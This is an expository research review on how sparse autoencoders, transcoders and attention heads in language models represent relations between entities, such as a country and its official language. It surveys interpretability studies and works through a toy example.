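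Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true directions, up to order and scale. The proof requires that the model encode concepts linearly, that there be no more varying concepts than dimensions, and that the concepts not always change together. Ordinary SAEs have no comparable guarantee. They also report many settings in which their method steers single concepts better than SAEs do. However, each direction the method learns is a translation, so it can represent a change from pink to grey, but not a map from countries to languages. Nobody appears to have run the experiment that Wattenberg and Viégas suggested, which uses differences between tokens of the same text.

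Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for the same kind of structure in the columns of an existing dictionary. If one vector takes countries to their capitals, then Vienna − Austria should be close to Bern − Switzerland, and the four points should form a parallelogram, or a trapezoid if the two differences have the same direction but different lengths. They computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped similar ones with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, expecting each cluster to match one relation. In SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, they "found mostly noise".

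To find out why, they examined the model's own early-layer activations for word pairs with known relations. These did not form good parallelograms either. One of the main directions of variation was word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. The shapes became much clearer after the team removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis. But this method finds the projection that best separates groups the researcher specified, so some of the improvement is expected from the method itself. The clear parallelograms also appear in the projected activations, not in the SAE dictionary where the search began.

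This tested whether adding one vector, the simplest form an operator can have, can *carry out* a relation. The largely negative result fits Hernandez and colleagues' finding that adding a vector matches the model less often than applying a fitted matrix does.

### Turning an operator into directions

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found a more productive link between operators and features. They take the W and b that the Jacobian method gives for a relation and run the map backwards from each possible answer o:

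v = W†(o − b)

W† is an approximate inverse that uses only the 192 strongest directions of W. They average over training examples and scale v to length one, and call the result a linear relational concept. It is a direction in the subject's space for one relation with one answer, such as "located in the country: France". To classify a new subject, they take the inner product of its vector with the direction for each possible answer and choose the answer with the largest product.

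In the toy example, inverting W_lang at ans(French) gives lang(French), and inverting it at ans(Spanish) gives lang(Spanish). Peru's vector has an inner product of 0 with lang(French) and 1 with lang(Spanish), which is correct. Inverting the lookup table W_table at ans(French) instead gives an equal mix of id(France) and id(Senegal). With W_table, Peru scores 0 for both languages, so testing on this held-out country distinguishes W_lang from W_table.

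The procedure breaks an operator into parts that a dictionary could hold. Each term of W_lang pairs a direction v with its answer o. For example, one term reads lang(French) and writes ans(French). A relation with thirty possible answers has thirty such terms. No single feature stands for the relation, but a family of features could if something also connects each one to its answer.

Chanin and colleagues tested the directions on the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, using half the examples for training and half for testing. In Llama-2-7B, the directions gave the right answer for 81 percent of test subjects, averaged over relations. A linear support vector machine (a standard classifier) trained on the same activations reached 73 percent, and averaging the vectors of subjects with the same answer reached 70 percent. They also edited subjects by subtracting the direction for the old answer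 and adding the direction for a new one. This made the new answer more probable than the old one in 78 percent of cases, compared with 69 and 55 percent for the other two methods. Results for GPT-J were similar, with 81 percent accuracy and 84 percent of edits successful.

Part of the improvement came from a change to the operator. Hernandez and colleagues always mapped to the final layer, whereas Chanin and colleagues took the answer's vector from an earlier layer, layer 21 in Llama-2-7B. When they used the final layer and only the answer's first token, accuracy fell to 74 percent, about the same as for the support vector machine, although edits worked just as well.

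Because the test subjects are new and the edits change the model's output, this comes close to testing whether the directions carry out the map. But every answer in the test set also appeared in at least one training example, so the team had to leave out one-to-one relations such as capitals, where no two countries share an answer. The directions also come from labelled examples, so the results don't show whether an SAE, which is trained without labels, would find the same ones.

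### Do SAE latents separate an entity's attributes?

The RAVEL benchmark is relevant to that question because it tests whether a method can find separate parts of an entity's vector for separate attributes. For example, the experimenter replaces the "country" part of Paris's vector with the same part of Tokyo's and lets the model continue. The model should now place Paris in Japan but still give its other attributes correctly. The score averages the success rates for changing the intended attribute and for leaving the others unchanged. Replacing the "country" part is the same kind of intervention as replacing lang(French) with lang(Spanish) in the toy vector for France.

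The original paper, *RAVEL* (2024), tested an SAE for Llama-2-7B on six attributes of cities, where it scored 52.8 out of 100. It left other attributes unchanged 82 percent of the time but changed the intended one only 24 percent of the time, and only 5 percent when that attribute was language. Swapping a learned selection of the model's own neurons scored slightly higher, at 56.8.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, compared four publicly available SAEs. They used the 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 small knows. For each SAE, they trained one mask that selects which latents to swap to change the country but keep the continent, and another for the reverse. They did the same with neurons as a baseline. As an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment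 search (DAS), a supervised method that rotates the activation until some of the new coordinates control the country and others the continent.

| What the experimenters swapped | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
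| Apollo SAE (end-to-end) | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE (end-to-end, downstream) | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |
| DAS (supervised) | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |

The high DAS scores show that GPT-2 does encode country and continent in separable linear subspaces. The SAEs did not isolate them.

A score of about 70 is also less impressive than it looks. To change the country, the neuron mask in layer 1 swapped 89 percent of all neurons. The country changed in 96 percent of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46 percent. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12 percent of neurons, which kept the country intact in 97 percent of cases and gave the intended continent in 48 percent. Swapping every neuron in the first test and none in the second would probably give roughly these numbers, because two of the cities will often be on the same continent anyway. The OpenAI SAE's figures are within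 a few points of these, so it may have separated the two attributes very little.

A low score can mean that the SAE lost information about the cities rather than that it mixed the attributes together. Replacing the layer 1 activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without swapping anything, preserved 95 percent of the model's knowledge of the cities for the OpenAI SAE, about half for the Bloom SAE and almost none for one of the Apollo SAEs.

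*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark suite, includes a larger version of the test. It uses Gemma-2-2B and covers the country, continent and language of cities and the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. The team trained masks on 7,000 examples and tested them on 3,000. Of seven SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs did best on RAVEL at the usual levels of sparsity. These train nested dictionaries, so a small set of general latents must reconstruct the input without the more specific ones. The supervised reference method scored 0.87.

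In the same suite, RAVEL scores were best when more than 400 latents were active at once, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. This fits the toy example, in which sparsity favored a single latent for France over three latents for its parts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent. If so, the sparsity that is supposed to make latents interpretable also makes it harder to separate the attributes that relations need.

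Of the three senses of capturing a relation, RAVEL tests only part of the most demanding one. It checks whether the language is separate from everything else, which a map that reads out the language requires. The rest of the model still applies the relation, so a perfect score would not show that any part of the dictionary connects "French-speaking" to the answer "French".

### Features for tasks

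SAEs have done better at marking relations. Much of the evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it answers "slow". Earlier work found that averaging the activations at the arrows over many prompts for the same task gives a *task vector* (also called a function vector). Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", makes the model produce the antonym.

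Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, asked which SAE latents make up a task vector. Passing the vector through the SAE of Gemma-1 2B gave more than ten active latents on average, mostly irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction worked less well than the original. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, unlike anything in the SAE's training data. They therefore started from this decomposition and adjusted the latents' weights to minimise the model's loss on prompts without examples, plus an L1 penalty on the weights. This removed about 70 percent of the active latents while preserving or improving the vector's effect.

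Some of the remaining latents were what they call task-execution features, which are active in ordinary text just before the model completes a task. The one for antonyms, for example, is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with examples, about 90 percent of these features' total activation is on the arrows. When the team added individual features to prompts without examples, most improved the model's predictions on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Translation was an exception because several translation tasks shared one generic feature, while a separate feature specified the language.

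The team also found task-detection features, which activate earlier in the prompt, where an example has just completed the task. Disabling them also disabled the task-execution features, to which they connect through attention and MLP layers.

The "task-execution" latents mark the relation but don't carry it out, despite their name and the team's description of them as implementing the task. The antonym latent adds the same vector after "hot" as after "big", so the difference between "cold" and "small" must come from the rest of the model. The steering experiments show that the model acts on these markers, which a correlation alone would not show.

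Results from a much smaller model provide some independent support for this reading. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) trained a transformer on a mixture of regression problems. As training progressed, the model developed a distinct representation for each type of problem and applied a different procedure depending on which representation was active. The representation of the task and the procedure for solving it were separate parts of the computation.

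If a relation marker is enough, an SAE can be trained to have one. *AlignSAE* (2025) trains an SAE on GPT-2 with one reserved latent for each relation, alongside 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary ones. An extra loss term trains the correct reserved latent to be the most active at the end of the question, just before the model answers.

### Links between latents

"Is a" is also a relation, as in "a chicken is a bird". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for this relation between latents. They linked a general latent to a more specific one if the general latent was usually active when the specific one was. They worked only with images, using SAEs trained on the outputs of CLIP, the vision model DINOv2 and the image encodings of Gemma-4 E2B.

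For CLIP, a standard SAE produced a graph of about 2,100 latents (roughly a third of the dictionary) and 3,000 links. Many links were sensible, but most hierarchies had only two levels. One Matryoshka design reached five or six levels. In its graph, a latent for birds led to one for chickens, which led to roosters, hens and eggs. The bird latent also covered angels, presumably because of their wings, and a latent for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables. An SAE with a hierarchy built into its architecture had consistent links by construction, but its lower-level latents were generally no more specific than the ones above them.

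This tests the second sense of capturing a relation, reproducing known pairs. The graph is a list of links that someone has to extract from observed activations. It contains no rule for mapping a new kind of bird to "bird".

The study is more informative about feature absorption, a problem that affects any attempt to read a relation from latents. Karvonen and colleagues explain it with cases in which one concept implies another, as India implies Asia. An SAE can activate one fewer latent for India by learning one latent for India and another for "Asia except India". An operator that reads the continent from the second latent would then work for most Asian countries but fail without warning for India. It is hard to predict which cases a latent will miss. A latent for words beginning with S, for instance, might miss an arbitrary 5 percent of them.

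Grandien and colleagues also found a softer form of absorption, in which both latents are active but the general one tends to become weaker as the specific one becomes stronger. The Matryoshka designs reduced the all-or-nothing form but remained susceptible to the soft one. A linear map that multiplies the general latent's activation by a fixed weight would then produce too little of the answer for the entities that have a strong latent of their own.

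### New combinations of familiar features

For a relation to work on new entities, the latents must respond correctly to new combinations of attributes. In the toy example, the training set includes French-speaking countries in Europe and Africa and Spanish-speaking countries in America, but no French-speaking countries in America. If the latent for "French-speaking" partly relies on signs of Europe or Africa, it may fail on an American country such as Haiti, where French is an official language.

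Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They generated activations as sparse sums of 50 to 10,000 concepts, with fewer dimensions than concepts, and withheld certain combinations from training. In the simplest case, the training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test data pairs concept 1 with concept 3. A classifier had to decide from the latents whether concept 1 was strongly present.

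The task is solvable, since an algorithm called FISTA, which searches for the best sparse combination separately for each input, reached about 97 percent accuracy on the new combinations when given the true dictionary. SAEs of several designs did not consistently outperform a linear classifier applied directly to the activations, and they still trailed it with more training data.

An SAE could fail here because its encoder picks the wrong latents or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. The team tested this by keeping each SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. This made little difference, and the team found that many of the dictionary directions were substantially wrong. A classical method that learns the dictionary with FISTA in the loop did better with up to about 500 concepts, scoring 92 percent against 83 for the linear classifier. With thousands of concepts,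 it also learned poor dictionaries.

According to the study's theoretical analysis, if a hundred of a million concepts are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover which ones are active, while a linear method needs about 20,000. GPT-J and many other models have 4,096, enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one. A relation operator W reads the subject's vector linearly, so it could miss attributes that the vector contains. This is one reason some relations might look nonlinear even when the model represents every attribute as a direction. Linear operators could still work, though, because the 20,000 figure is for recovering all concepts, and each operator needs only the few attributes that matter for its relation.

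The study tests whether a latent for an attribute keeps its meaning for entities unlike those in the training data, which the third sense of capturing a relation presupposes. It doesn't test any of the three senses themselves, because its data contain no relations. There is less evidence from real models. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using SAE latents averaged 94.6 percent, compared with 95.6 for the raw activations and 95.8 for the classical method. But the test texts contained the same combinations of concepts as the training texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds combinations from training.

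## Can transcoder features together carry out a relation?

An SAE does not connect its latent for "French-speaking" to its latent for the answer "French". A single transcoder latent can, by reading the first direction and writing the second, but a relation with many answers needs many such latents. Whether these latents together form a relation operator depends on what activates them.

### The map inside a transcoder

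Let eᵢ be the direction that latent i reads, dᵢ the direction it writes and bᵢ its bias. For an input x, let S be the set of latents that are active. The inactive ones contribute nothing, so the output is

y ≈ c + Σ dᵢ (eᵢ · x + bᵢ), summed over the latents i in S

where c is a constant. If x changes a little without switching any latent on or off, y changes by a fixed matrix times the change in x. That matrix is the transcoder's Jacobian:

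J_S = Σ dᵢ eᵢᵀ, summed over the latents i in S

When S is fixed, the transcoder therefore has the same form as a linear relational embedding, W x + b. Each dᵢ eᵢᵀ has rank one, meaning all its outputs lie along a single direction, so the rank of J_S is at most the number of active latents. This limit may not be a problem, because the edits of Hernandez and colleagues also used only a small fraction of the directions in each W. However, their maps covered many layers, while a transcoder usually covers one.

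However, S depends on the input. A transcoder contains a different affine map for each set of latents that an input can activate, all built from the same rank-one pieces. This is why *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) can treat transcoders as a special case of weight decomposition. One matrix would serve for the whole relation if every country activated the same latents, but if each country activates its own, the group may be only a list of facts.

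### Eight latents or five

In the toy example, suppose the transcoder receives a country's vector plus ask(language) or ask(continent). It could use a separate latent for each combination of country and question. One would read id(France) + ask(language) and write ans(French), and another would read id(France) + ask(continent) and write ans(Europe). The four training countries and two questions require eight latents. None of them activates for Peru, so the group is a lookup table.

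The latents could instead read an attribute together with a question. For example, one latent reads lang(French) + ask(language) and writes ans(French) for any French-speaking country. This takes one latent per answer, so five latents cover the two languages and three continents. Peru's vector contains lang(Spanish) and cont(America), so these latents produce the correct answer to both questions about Peru.

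Each latent must be active only if the attribute *and* the question are present. A bias of −1.5 achieves this:

activation = ReLU(attribute + request − 1.5)

For the latent that writes ans(French), the four cases are:

| Input | lang(French) | ask(language) | Sum − 1.5 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, language | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| France, continent | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Spain, language | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
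| Spain, continent | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The threshold lets the layer write only the answer to the question asked. A single affine map could give that answer the highest score, but it could not keep the other answers out of the output. The two designs again differ when lang(Spanish) replaces lang(French) in France's vector: the five-latent design switches to Spanish, while the eight-latent design still produces French.

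The difference in the number of latents grows with the number of countries. For 190 countries, the lookup table needs 380 latents, whereas the other design needs a new latent only when a new language or continent appears. Capitals would not reduce the number of latents, because each country has its own, so a latent for "capital is Lima" would apply only to Peru.

A relation can pass the test for linearity on new subjects even if the transcoder divides it among latents that are never active together, as it does here. On the question about France's language, only one of the five latents is active, so the Jacobian has rank one and contains nothing about Spanish. Averaging the Jacobians and constants over the four training countries, as Hernandez and colleagues did over eight subjects, adds the Spanish piece. For Peru, the averaged map gives 0.25 of ans(Spanish) and −0.25 of ans(French), which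 is the right answer. The same procedure applied to the lookup table gives −0.25 of each, so the two answers tie.

### Where the facts are stored

The five latents succeed on Peru only because an earlier part of the model put lang(Spanish) into Peru's vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) analysed this division of labour for N subjects and R relations, where each relation pairs subjects with answers at random, so there is no pattern to exploit.

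With N subjects and R relations, an MLP that recognises every subject–relation pair needs a width on the order of N × R. A width on the order of R × log N is provably enough if training can also shape the subjects' embeddings. In the construction used for the proof, each subject's embedding contains one block per relation that encodes the answer for that relation. The MLP uses ReLU gates to let through only the block for the queried relation. The total number of parameters stays about the same because the embeddings now store the facts.

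Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations to see whether ordinary training finds this solution. With 16 relations, the models needed at least 128 dimensions to learn every fact, or 512 if their input embeddings stayed fixed at random values. In the most informative test, which resembles the question about Peru, they froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded those facts in the old format. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share correctly, which a lookup table could not do.

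The errors support the same conclusion. When the embeddings had too few dimensions, 78 to 84 percent of the errors were correct answers for the same subject but a different relation, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance. In these cases, the model had found the subject's attributes but output the wrong one.

These are small models trained on artificial facts, and the study uses no sparse dictionary. Its only evidence on pretrained language models comes from linear probes on the subject's vector. In three models, the probes ranked the first token of the correct answer highest for 53 to 55 percent of held-out facts from a Wikipedia-based dataset, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. This suggests that the attributes are available in the vector, but it doesn't show how the model selects among them. The result is consistent with Christ and colleagues'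 conclusion that linear relation maps mostly extract properties.

A gate also needs the question and the attribute to be in the same place. According to *Relation Before Entity* (2026), information about the relation begins to control the output at the final token 10 to 16 tested layers before information about the entity does, a gap of 31 to 44 percent of the network's depth. Information about the entity is available at the entity's own token from the earliest layers but reaches the final token later. We would expect this order if the question were already in place when the attribute arrived, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

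### A group of latents for "greater than"

Dunefsky and colleagues gave an early example of a relation spread over several transcoder latents. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37, and earlier work had traced much of this behaviour to the MLP in layer 10. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 versions of the prompt, one for each start year from 1700 to 1799, and looked for the latents in that layer whose activation varied most.

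Each of the top latents was active for starting years in a certain range and raised the scores of later years. Together the latents approximated "greater than", with each covering part of the number line and none representing the whole relation. Keeping only a handful of latents and setting the rest to zero preserved most of the model's performance, while keeping the same number of neurons resulted in worse performance.

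The approximation was imperfect. Adding the 24th-ranked latent, which raised all years about equally, made performance drop sharply, and even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP. "Greater than" is also an easy case for a small group of latents, because neighbouring years need nearly the same answers, while neighbouring countries may not.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known factual example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. They then used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, each of which reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used it to compute an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active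 latent contributed to other latents and to the answer on a single prompt. Finally, they grouped latents with similar meanings by hand.

In the simplified graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents. Separately, "capital" latents activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. Both routes lead to a "say Austin" group. The team tested the graph by changing groups of latents in the real model:

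| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers Sacramento |

The "say a capital" group is a relation marker. It favours capitals in general, and information about the state then singles out Austin. The constant seemed to play the same role in the experiments of Rohweder and colleagues.

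The swap to California shows that the state is a separate input to the computation and that the same request works with more than one state. It does not show that the group is a reusable map like the five latents. The model had already learned California's capital, so a table with one entry for Texas and one for California would pass the same test. For a one-to-one relation such as capitals, different subjects can share only the request, and the link from each state to its capital has to be stored separately.

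Some replacements with places that are not US states required a stronger intervention to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the latents for these places fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt. The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas, so a memorised association and a two-step computation can both contribute to the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes.

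### Adding evidence instead of applying a threshold

*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), gives a simpler factual example from an 18-layer model. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to latents that promote basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from "Michael Jordan" to latents about basketball, which promote "basketball" and suppress "football". Suppressing either the sport latents or the Michael Jordan latents greatly reduced the score for basketball but had a smaller effect on the other group of latents.

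Each route raises the scores of several possible answers, and basketball scores highest because both routes raise its score, so neither needs a latent that detects "Michael Jordan *and* sport". In this additive selection, described earlier, the answer is selected at the final choice of token, whereas the thresholded latents in the toy example select it inside the MLP. Real models can combine the two mechanisms, so we can't tell which one produced the answer just by finding separate latents for the request and the attribute.

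### Which latents change when a fact changes

To find the latents behind individual facts, Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that, for instance, it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They computed attribution graphs before and after the edit, using the same cross-layer transcoder of 426,000 latents.

The latents that disappeared included ones for the Louvre, the French Revolution and French port cities, while those that appeared included ones for Roman antiquity and rival popes. One latent that promotes French words turned up in 4 of 25 edits, and all four concerned French facts. This is some evidence of reuse, because there would be no reason to expect the same latent to recur if each subject had a separate entry in a table. But the latent may only help produce French-related answers, without linking them to any subject.

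The method is poorly suited to finding relation markers. Each edit changes the object but keeps the subject and relation, so latents that represent only the question should mostly stay the same and drop out of the comparison. The transcoder also described the model less accurately on the edited facts. A measure of how much of the graph runs through latents, rather than unexplained error, fell by about 0.3.

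Single latents rarely had much effect on the answer. When Friedman and Song simultaneously activated the top 5 percent of the latents that had appeared, in the unedited model, the new answer's score rose by 9.98 units. Activating the same number of latents chosen only for their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. These figures are medians or typical values from 24 edits, so they are only rough estimates, but they fit the view that groups of latents produce most of the effect.

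### A sparse map between two dictionaries

A transcoder latent gives a direction that the layer reads and one that it writes, but neither has to match a feature that someone has already named. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, start from named features on both sides. They train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, and add a penalty on the connections between them:

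loss = error of the input SAE + error of the output SAE + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output latent i changes with input latent j. Each SAE allows exactly k active latents per token, so with k = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of these rates can be nonzero on a given token. This makes the penalty practical to compute. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

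In the toy example, the rates for the language question would form a small table in which lang(French) affects only ans(French) and lang(Spanish) affects only ans(Spanish). This table is W_lang written in terms of latents. An ordinary pair of SAEs could contain the same latents, but their training doesn't favour a sparse table.

On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made the connections much sparser and reconstruction only slightly worse, and the latents remained about as interpretable as before. The connections were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, so the method seems to pick up something that the models learned.

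The Jacobian gives rates of change, which describe only small changes, so Farnik and colleagues also tested large ones. They subtracted 1 from an input latent, whose typical value was 2.5, and found that the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent for 97.7 percent of input-output pairs. They conclude that the MLP is mostly linear when described in terms of these latents.

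The Jacobian matrix may still differ between questions, because the test changes one latent at a time and holds the rest of the input fixed. For example, an output equal to attribute × request is linear in the attribute for any fixed request, so it would pass the test perfectly. But its slope is 1 when the request is present and 0 when it is absent. Finding a relation would require comparing the Jacobians from questions about language with those from questions about continents, then checking them on new countries. The study did not examine particular relations and left the interpretation of connected pairs to future work.

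### One prompt or every prompt?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas a relation operator should apply to every subject. Two graphs for the same relation may contain different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, apparently because the dictionary had split "say during" into more specific latents. A group of latents taken from one graph could therefore miss much of the relation.

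The usual reply is that the connections between latents do not depend on the prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that the direct contribution of latent i to a latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is

(activation of i) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the activation depends on the input, because the inner product dᵢ · eⱼ, called a virtual weight, is computed from the trained transcoders alone. In the toy example, we could take an earlier latent that writes ask(language) and list every later latent with a large virtual weight from it. The list would contain the latents for French and Spanish, and we could get the whole relation from their read and write directions without running any prompts.

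To test how much such weights reveal, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what latents do without looking at the text that activates them. In one case, the connections pointed to an opening bracket, surnames, years and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that the latent was active on semicolons in academic citations, and its activating examples confirmed this.

The difficulty is interference. Millions of latents share a space with far fewer dimensions, so most pairs have a nonzero virtual weight even if the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each weight V by a measure of joint activity:

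V × (average of aᵢ aⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the two latents. The strongest connections become easier to interpret, but the result now depends on a sample of text as well as on the weights. A pair that is absent from the sample gets a score of zero, however important it may be for a new subject. The measure also handles inhibition badly, since a latent that always suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time.

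### Addition as a test case

Virtual weights work best in narrow domains. Ameisen and colleagues studied all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for the two numbers feed latents for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", and these feed latents for sums that end in 5. Other latents estimate the size of the sum.

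The team calls the combination latents lookup-table features, but they are reusable in a way the eight toy latents are not. The latent for 6 and 9 helps with both 36 + 59 and 86 + 19. Only 100 ordered pairs of final digits are needed to cover the last digit of all 10,000 sums. So the contrast between a table and a map depends partly on what the entries are. A table of digits can be used to add numbers that never occurred together in training, just as a table of languages can be used to answer questions about a new country.

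The intermediate step is needed because no single latent can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Before the threshold, a latent's value is the sum of separate contributions from each number, so its values on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on both of the sums that equal 5, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, which equal 4 and 6. The same constraint applies to any latent that combines a subject with a request, which is one more reason to expect relations to occupy groups of latents.

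Interventions supported the general structure, though not every detail. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" in 36 + 59 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the last place would have given 92.

### How much interference remains

Outside such narrow domains, the evidence is less encouraging. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested virtual weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all of the roughly 331 million weights connecting tokens, positions, latents and outputs. They measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether removing each one made the predictions better or worse.

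Large weights could be useful, useless or harmful, so size alone was an unreliable guide to whether a weight helped. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, a sequence that never occurs in the training data. Other large weights were useful, such as those from a latent for Chinese text to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the weights that most affected predictions were overwhelmingly helpful.

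Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only about 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction error), but left roughly 100 million weights. Keeping just 1 percent seriously damaged performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that better filtering will not help much and that a sparse description requires a different set of basic units. Virtual weights are suitable for representing relations because they are the same for every subject, but reading a complete operator from them is not yet practical even in a tiny model.

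One could try to label the connections instead. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) describes a procedure that links a source concept to a target concept through transcoder latents. It then finds the sentences in which those latents contribute most to the link and uses them to propose a short name for the relation. This produces a graph of labelled pairs. But two links with the same label need not share any latents, so the graph reproduces known pairs without providing a way to map a new subject to its object.

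A more direct test would collect the transcoder latents for one relation from many subjects, build a single map from them, and apply it to held-out subjects. None of the studies above does this for a factual relation. The test would also have to account for attention. In "the official language of Peru is", the attribute starts at "Peru" and the answer forms at "is", so the relevant latents connect through attention heads, and the strength of the connection depends on where those heads attend. The basic virtual weights omit these paths, and attribution graphs include them only by treating each prompt's attention pattern as fixed.

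## What happens when attention carries out the relation?

In the prompt "Peru's official language is", the activation at "Peru" cannot reflect the words that follow, because each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A dictionary trained on single positions might contain the latents lang(Spanish), active at "Peru", and ans(Spanish), active at "is". If an attention head converts the first into the second while moving information from "Peru" to "is", the relation operator is in the head, and neither latent describes it.

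### The two matrices of an attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and two d × d matrices define each one. The query-key matrix scores pairs of tokens. For the token that receives information (the query, at position q) and a token that might supply it (the key, at position k), the score is

score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

up to a scaling constant. This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in either activation when the other is held fixed. A function called softmax turns the scores for one query into positive weights α that add up to one. The output-value matrix then determines what the head writes:

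output at q = Σ α(q, k) W_OV x_k, summed over the positions k

When the attention weights are fixed, the head applies a purely linear map to the subject's vector, so W_OV could be a relation operator by itself. Its rank is limited (to 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions), but edits by Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this may be enough for many relations.

In the toy example, a head for languages could have

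W_OV = W_lang, W_QK = 5 ask(language) (lang(French) + lang(Spanish))ᵀ

The token "is" contains ask(language) and "Peru" contains lang(Spanish), so this pair scores 5. If the prompt's four other tokens all score 0, "Peru" gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97 percent, of the attention, and the head writes 0.97 of ans(Spanish). When the question is about continents, every token scores 0, "Peru" gets 20 percent, and the head writes 0.2 of ans(Spanish). Attention thus performs the nonlinear selection that no single affine map can. The head works for Peru because its output-value matrix, W_lang, reads a shared attribute. If that matrix were W_table, the head would attend to Peru just as strongly but write nothing.

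### How models retrieve a fact from the subject

The standard account of factual recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts per model that the model completed correctly. The study blocked the last token from attending to chosen positions over a window of layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 percent in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject, the same order that *Relation Before Entity* found in 2026.

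To see what the subject's vector contains by the time the last token reads it, they also projected the vector onto the vocabulary and measured the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose to nearly 50 percent in the upper layers. Removing the updates from ten early MLP layers cut it by about 88 percent in GPT-2, while removing attention updates cut it by less than 30 percent. This is direct evidence for the enrichment that property read-out requires.

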